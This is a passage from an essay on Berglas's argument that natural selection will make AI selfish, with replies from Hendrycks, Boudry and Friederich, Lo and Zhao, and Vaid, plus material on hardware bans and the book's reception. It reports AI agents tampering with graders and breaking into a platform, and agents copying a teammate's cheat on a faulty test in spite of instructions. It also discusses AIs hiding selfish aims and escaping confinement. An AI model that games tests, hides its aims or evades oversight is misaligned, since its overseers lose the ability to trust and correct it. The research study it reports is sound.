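While people have control, Berglas's reasoning points towards friendly AI. He says domestic animals survive by having traits that persuade their owners to let them live and breed, so "a horse should be fast, a pig should be fat". He accepts that making people happy could likewise help software exist, as long as people really control it. A commenter in 2014 added that this was already happening, because people were choosing artificial assistants that seemed friendly.

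*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that people select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive or sycophantic, the opposite of selfish. On this view, people needn't fear that AI will enslave them, and should worry more about chatbots that make unrealistic beliefs more extreme by agreeing with them.

Hendrycks argues that human choice offers much less protection than this. Natural selection needs variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how well the variants spread, and AI systems meet all three conditions. He says selection will favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. If a company can easily switch off one AI, but another is so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance, the second is more likely to last. Similarly,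 if one firm tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options and will tend to do better.

Hendrycks fills in the step that Berglas assumed. In Hendrycks's account, people lose control because they hand it over to AIs. Firms and armies that let AIs make more decisions beat those that don't, and over time they stop checking the results. AIs will trade favours only with people who still have something to offer. Hendrycks also shares Berglas's doubts about the paper-clip maker, which he thinks would do badly against AIs without "such senseless obsessions". But he doesn't think each AI's goal would be to exist, since an AI might spread its information best by sacrificing itself for its relatives.

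Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, because a dog that attacks people is unlikely to have puppies. Selection produces selfishness when it is blind, and they think Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for the blind kind. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to build, release and discontinue, so these systems are domesticated. That doesn't make them safe, since an army could breed the equivalent of a fighting dog.

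Hendrycks anticipated some of this in an appendix, where he says that breeders under competitive pressure don't choose freely, because they pick whatever keeps them in business. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has often made technology safer. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become very safe because passengers and regulators insist on it. This is a fair answer to the claim that competition always erodes safety. But airline passengers are choosing a service that could kill them, while someone who buys a ruthless AI negotiator may be happy for other people to bear the harm. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many uses and its workings are opaque.

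Breeders can also select only for what they can see. An AI that already had selfish aims might hide them, though Boudry and Friederich object that this presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their objection is a good reply to the claim that evolution alone makes AIs selfish, but it is less reassuring about safety, since the aims might come from somewhere else, such as a flaw in training. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People selecting among AIs that behaved this way would have trouble knowing what they were producing.

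The two sides are closer than they first appear. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they went "feral", meaning that they copied themselves and competed without human supervision. In his popular essay *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) says that the work led him to take evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich became less worried about them. They still doubt that selection would be blind after people lost control, since intelligent machines would plan their own evolution. But planning doesn't remove competition, since every company plans its products and the market still eliminates some companies.

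### How long would breeding work?

Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model of this question, in which some AIs spend resources on helping people and others spend everything on copying themselves. Helping humanity in general doesn't give an AI an advantage over its selfish rivals, because they benefit from a thriving humanity too. Helpful AIs gain their advantage from disasters. AIs of the same lineage share software and hardware, so one fault can hit them all, and people may choose to restore the ones that helped them.

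A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A selfish lineage doubles every year, while a helpful one grows by a factor of 1.8. Once in ten years a fault strikes, after which people restore half of the helpful lineage but only a tenth of the selfish one. After nine normal years and one fault, the lineages have grown by these factors:

selfish: 2^9 × 0.1 ≈ 51

helpful: 1.8^9 × 0.5 ≈ 99

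The helpful lineage wins, although it grows more slowly in every normal year. If the selfish AIs learn to make their own repairs and also recover half their number, their factor becomes 2^9 × 0.5 = 256, and helping people no longer gives an advantage.

So people in the model are protected because AIs depend on them and because people reward the right AIs. Lo and Zhao find that both protections can fail. A growing population of AIs can spread human help too thinly, and people may leave it to others to tell good AIs from bad ones. Strong penalties can favour AIs that only look helpful. Even if selection preserves some helpfulness, there may be too little for people to survive. These findings depend on the model's assumptions, but they clarify Berglas's remark that pleasing people works for as long as people have control.

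### Cheating that spreads between agents

Behaviour can also spread among AIs without anybody breeding for it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and instructed them not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. In the first experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

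In networks of 256 agents, where no work carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. This was imitation and not natural selection, since the models' weights stayed fixed and no agent left more copies of itself because it had cheated. It looks a little like Berglas's example of bacteria passing plasmids to one another.

Hendrycks counts imitation as one way traits pass from one generation of AIs to the next, so the experiments bear on his argument. They suggest that this kind of inheritance is weak so far. When a fresh agent took over with only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated 39% of the time, not much above the 32% for agents that started with an empty record. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the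 faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats could have a lasting effect if they got into the training data of later models.

The results fit badly with Berglas's picture of an AGI that has no tribe and calculates everything for itself. The agents often said they copied the cheat because the team had accepted it. Vaid notes that language models reproduce some patterns of human judgment, including conformity, so they may have learned from people to follow the group.

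## What Berglas thought could be done, and how the book was received

If competition between AIs would produce minds with no use for people, the safest course might be to prevent it from starting, and Berglas proposed something like this in the 2012 essay. According to Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), he wanted to stop AGI research and outlaw the production of more powerful hardware. He also wanted to make new processors less powerful and destroy existing ones, because he believed that people would very soon be able to build computers as powerful as human brains.

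Destroying computers follows from Berglas's estimates, extreme as it sounds. If only a few insights were missing, a freeze on new chips would come too late, because existing desktop computers would be powerful enough. Governments also can't confiscate insights, so they would have to control processors, which are physical objects made in factories.

### Could governments control the chips?

The plan is less hopeless than it sounds because few companies make chips, and their factories, unlike some drug labs, are too large and complex to hide. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen mentions Berglas as an earlier proponent of regulating hardware and asks whether it could work. When Branwen wrote, fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty manufacturers could make chips by an old process, but only five could make the most advanced kind.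 A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and one factory used around 60 megawatts of electricity.

Regulation might push manufacturers into smaller plants, but Branwen argues that this would still give the regulators what they wanted. In Branwen's view, advanced chips are affordable only because each plant makes enormous numbers of them, so smaller plants would make more expensive chips and improve them more slowly.

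Branwen also compares chips with nuclear weapons. People once expected dozens of countries to get the bomb, but the number stayed in single figures, and the newcomers' bombs were crude by American or Russian standards. Branwen concludes that the most advanced version of a technology is much easier to control than a version several decades old. This suggests that a ban on better chips could work, but that the other half of Berglas's proposal would be much harder to carry out, because the processors he wanted to destroy were old, cheap and in nearly every home and office.

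Branwen also differed from Berglas in being mainly interested in delaying brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail for it to run. Emulation needs a huge amount of computing power, whereas an AGI designed from scratch might need far less if somebody found efficient algorithms. On this view, slower chips make it more likely that designed AGI, the kind Berglas feared, comes first. Branwen doesn't argue for slowing chips down, either, and points out that delaying economic growth kills people too.

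The point about factories has held up well. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and since 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China. The restrictions show governments using the bottleneck that Branwen described, though they are not a precedent for a general halt, because the American aim was to stay ahead.

### Why he gave up on it

Sotala and Yampolskiy don't consider giving up AGI a viable option, because they say nobody has ever permanently given up a general technology with so many uses. Advocates of bans often cite China, which stopped its great sea voyages in the 1400s, and Japan, which gave up firearms in the 1600s. Branwen uses both cases to argue that enough political will can reverse a technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that neither change lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War.

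They are answering different questions. Japan's policy failed as a permanent solution, but a pause of that length would appeal to anyone worried about AGI in the next few decades. The more recent precedents have other problems. Western countries gave up the pesticide DDT and the gases that damaged the ozone layer when reasonable substitutes existed, but AGI probably has none. Countries also renounced biological weapons without giving up vaccine research, but with AGI it is hard to say where the safe research ends.

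A ban would also have to cover every country capable of breaking it. Branwen thought China very unlikely to join, because its government depended on economic growth and saw the international system as biased against China. Sotala and Yampolskiy worry that limits in one country could encourage others to race ahead. They still support regulation in general, because they consider an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes.

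By the time their survey appeared in December 2014, Berglas no longer thought it possible to restrict hardware effectively or otherwise prevent AGI, according to a footnote based on personal communication with him. He may well still have thought a ban would be good. The book came out about two months later, so the ban proposed in the essay is not a reliable guide to the book's position. Neither the publisher's description nor the draft extracts include a proposed remedy.

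Berglas's theory leaves him with few alternatives. For the long term, Sotala and Yampolskiy have most hope for machines that learn human values or think in a broadly human way. Berglas expects any goals people give a machine to drift eventually, so in his view neither approach would last. Confining an early AGI might give people more time, but most writers in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey think confinement would fail against a machine far cleverer than its guards.

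The economist Robin Hanson suggests relying on law and trade, so that AGIs respect people's property and let humanity retire on its savings. The survey's counterexample is the British working horse, whose numbers fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of its feed. This is a problem for Hanson's proposal, and it also shows how Berglas's point about domestic animals could count against people once they are the ones who have to be useful.

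Berglas could still have recommended delay, because his argument is about what happens eventually. A machine that stayed friendly for a century would be worth having even if its successors were not friendly.

### The same demand in 2025

Much better-known writers now advocate the idea that Berglas dropped. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, and it became a New York Times bestseller. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) places their book in a tradition dating to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines. Berglas's book belongs to the same tradition.

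On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that they are advocating control of how many advanced AI chips individuals can own. They agree that they are, and add that they also want a ban on research. They suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of Nvidia's powerful H100 AI chips without monitoring. Nine would cost at least $270,000. They admit that something would be lost, but they think too low a limit would only hamper some interesting projects, while too high a limit would kill everyone.

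This is milder than what Berglas wanted, since it leaves ordinary computers alone. An H100 can do very roughly 10^15 operations per second, so eight of them can do

8 × 10^15 operations per second

Sotala and Yampolskiy quote two estimates for the human brain, 10^14 from the roboticist Hans Moravec and 10^17 from Bostrom. The permitted chips fall between the two, so by Berglas's reasoning they might already be too many. Yudkowsky and Soares can allow them because training a leading AI model takes vastly more computation than eight chips can supply. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human, gives an example of a limit of 10^27 operations for training a model. To reach it, eight H100s running flat out would need

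10^27 / (8 × 10^15) ≈ 1.25 × 10^11 seconds

or about 4,000 years.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to last. Even if new models were illegal, people could study the existing ones, learn something about how intelligence works and find more efficient algorithms, so Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the research too. They end up with the same two measures as Berglas did in 2012, for a similar reason. No government has imposed either measure, and his later pessimism could still turn out to be right.

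Fame hasn't guaranteed them attention either. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a March podcast episode with Soares, opens with the observation that more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a pause and that everybody then moved on to using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties.

### How LessWrong took it

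Berglas had a much smaller audience, and most of those who voted on his post disliked it. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* stood at −13, with 24% of the votes positive. If each vote counted for one point, the number of votes was

13 / (0.76 − 0.24) = 25

which makes about 6 in favour and 19 against. Berglas remarked that one had to go back over 100 posts to find another voted down so strongly. He insisted that he wasn't a troll and asked the people who had voted against him to explain why.

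Some commenters objected that Berglas had pasted long extracts from the book under a short post, and even a sympathetic reader said he should have linked to them. Another commenter called the whole thing "really long and full of unsupported statements" and thought it missed the point of what it was attacking. Someone else said, less politely, that bad reasoning gets voted down on LessWrong even when good arguments for the same position exist.

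That last complaint doesn't dispute the conclusion, which several readers thought had some merit. One found the main point quite valid, provided that Berglas wasn't assuming that every AGI prevents its values from drifting, and that he meant "goal" only in the sense that people say genes aim to reproduce. Another suggested that Hanson had already made a stronger version of the argument in his writing on competing AGIs.

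Readers also discussed whether the forum was being fair. One wondered if people saw the post as an attack on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The reply was that the most popular post in LessWrong's history was itself a criticism of the institute, by the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky. Somebody then asked what score Berglas's post would have got under Karnofsky's name. It probably would have done better, but titles that claim to know better tend to annoy people whoever writes them, and Berglas used his to declare the defeat of a thesis that he partly conceded in the comments.

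### Reviews and rival books

No established newspaper, magazine or journal seems to have reviewed the book. The Barnes & Noble page for the $2.99 ebook shows no customer reviews, but that means little because the book is also sold in several other places. Branwen refers to Berglas's essay, and so do Sotala and Yampolskiy in a survey published in a physics journal, but they took from it the hardware ban he had abandoned.

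He was also competing with books backed by publishers. *Our Final Invention*, by the documentary maker James Barrat, was published by Thomas Dunne Books in 2013. It was written for general readers and drew heavily on interviews with people in the field. Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, less than a year before Berglas's book. Bostrom is an academic philosopher and his book is harder to read, but most people argued about the subject in its terms for years afterwards. Later in 2015, MIT Press published *The Technological Singularity*, by the robotics professor Murray Shanahan, in a series of short introductions.

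Berglas covers some subjects more fully than these books do, above all AI techniques. Bostrom covers the history and state of the field in his opening chapter, and Barrat is more interested in the researchers and their warnings. Shanahan comes closest, since he also explains how the machines might work, but he has far less room and gives much of it to brain emulation and consciousness. A reader in 2015 who wanted to know what a Bayesian network was would have done better with Berglas, though his survey of techniques is also the part of the book that has dated most.

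According to the publisher's description, the book differs from other recent works in its strong focus on natural selection. This seems right as a statement about emphasis, since Barrat mostly follows Omohundro, and Bostrom discusses evolution mainly as one of several things that could go wrong in a world with many competing AIs.

But the idea of selection among digital minds wasn't new. Hanson had written about it in a 1994 essay on emulated human minds, or uploads. He argued that employers would copy the best workers who agreed to it, so over time most uploads would be ones that didn't mind being copied, or even deleted as long as another copy remained. Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that uploads might come under strong pressure to sacrifice single copies for the benefit of the rest. Both arguments start, as Berglas's does, from competition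 between minds that are easy to copy, but they end with minds that care little about their own existence. Berglas could say that the lineage of code is what has to survive, but then his super goal has much less to do with self-preservation in the usual sense.

Yudkowsky and Soares also rely heavily on evolution, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion from it. They too cite contraception, along with sweeteners that satisfy a taste for sugar without providing calories. They conclude that training a machine for one thing can give it an entirely different goal that nobody would have predicted. The sweeteners are harder for Berglas to explain because he assumes a single super goal.
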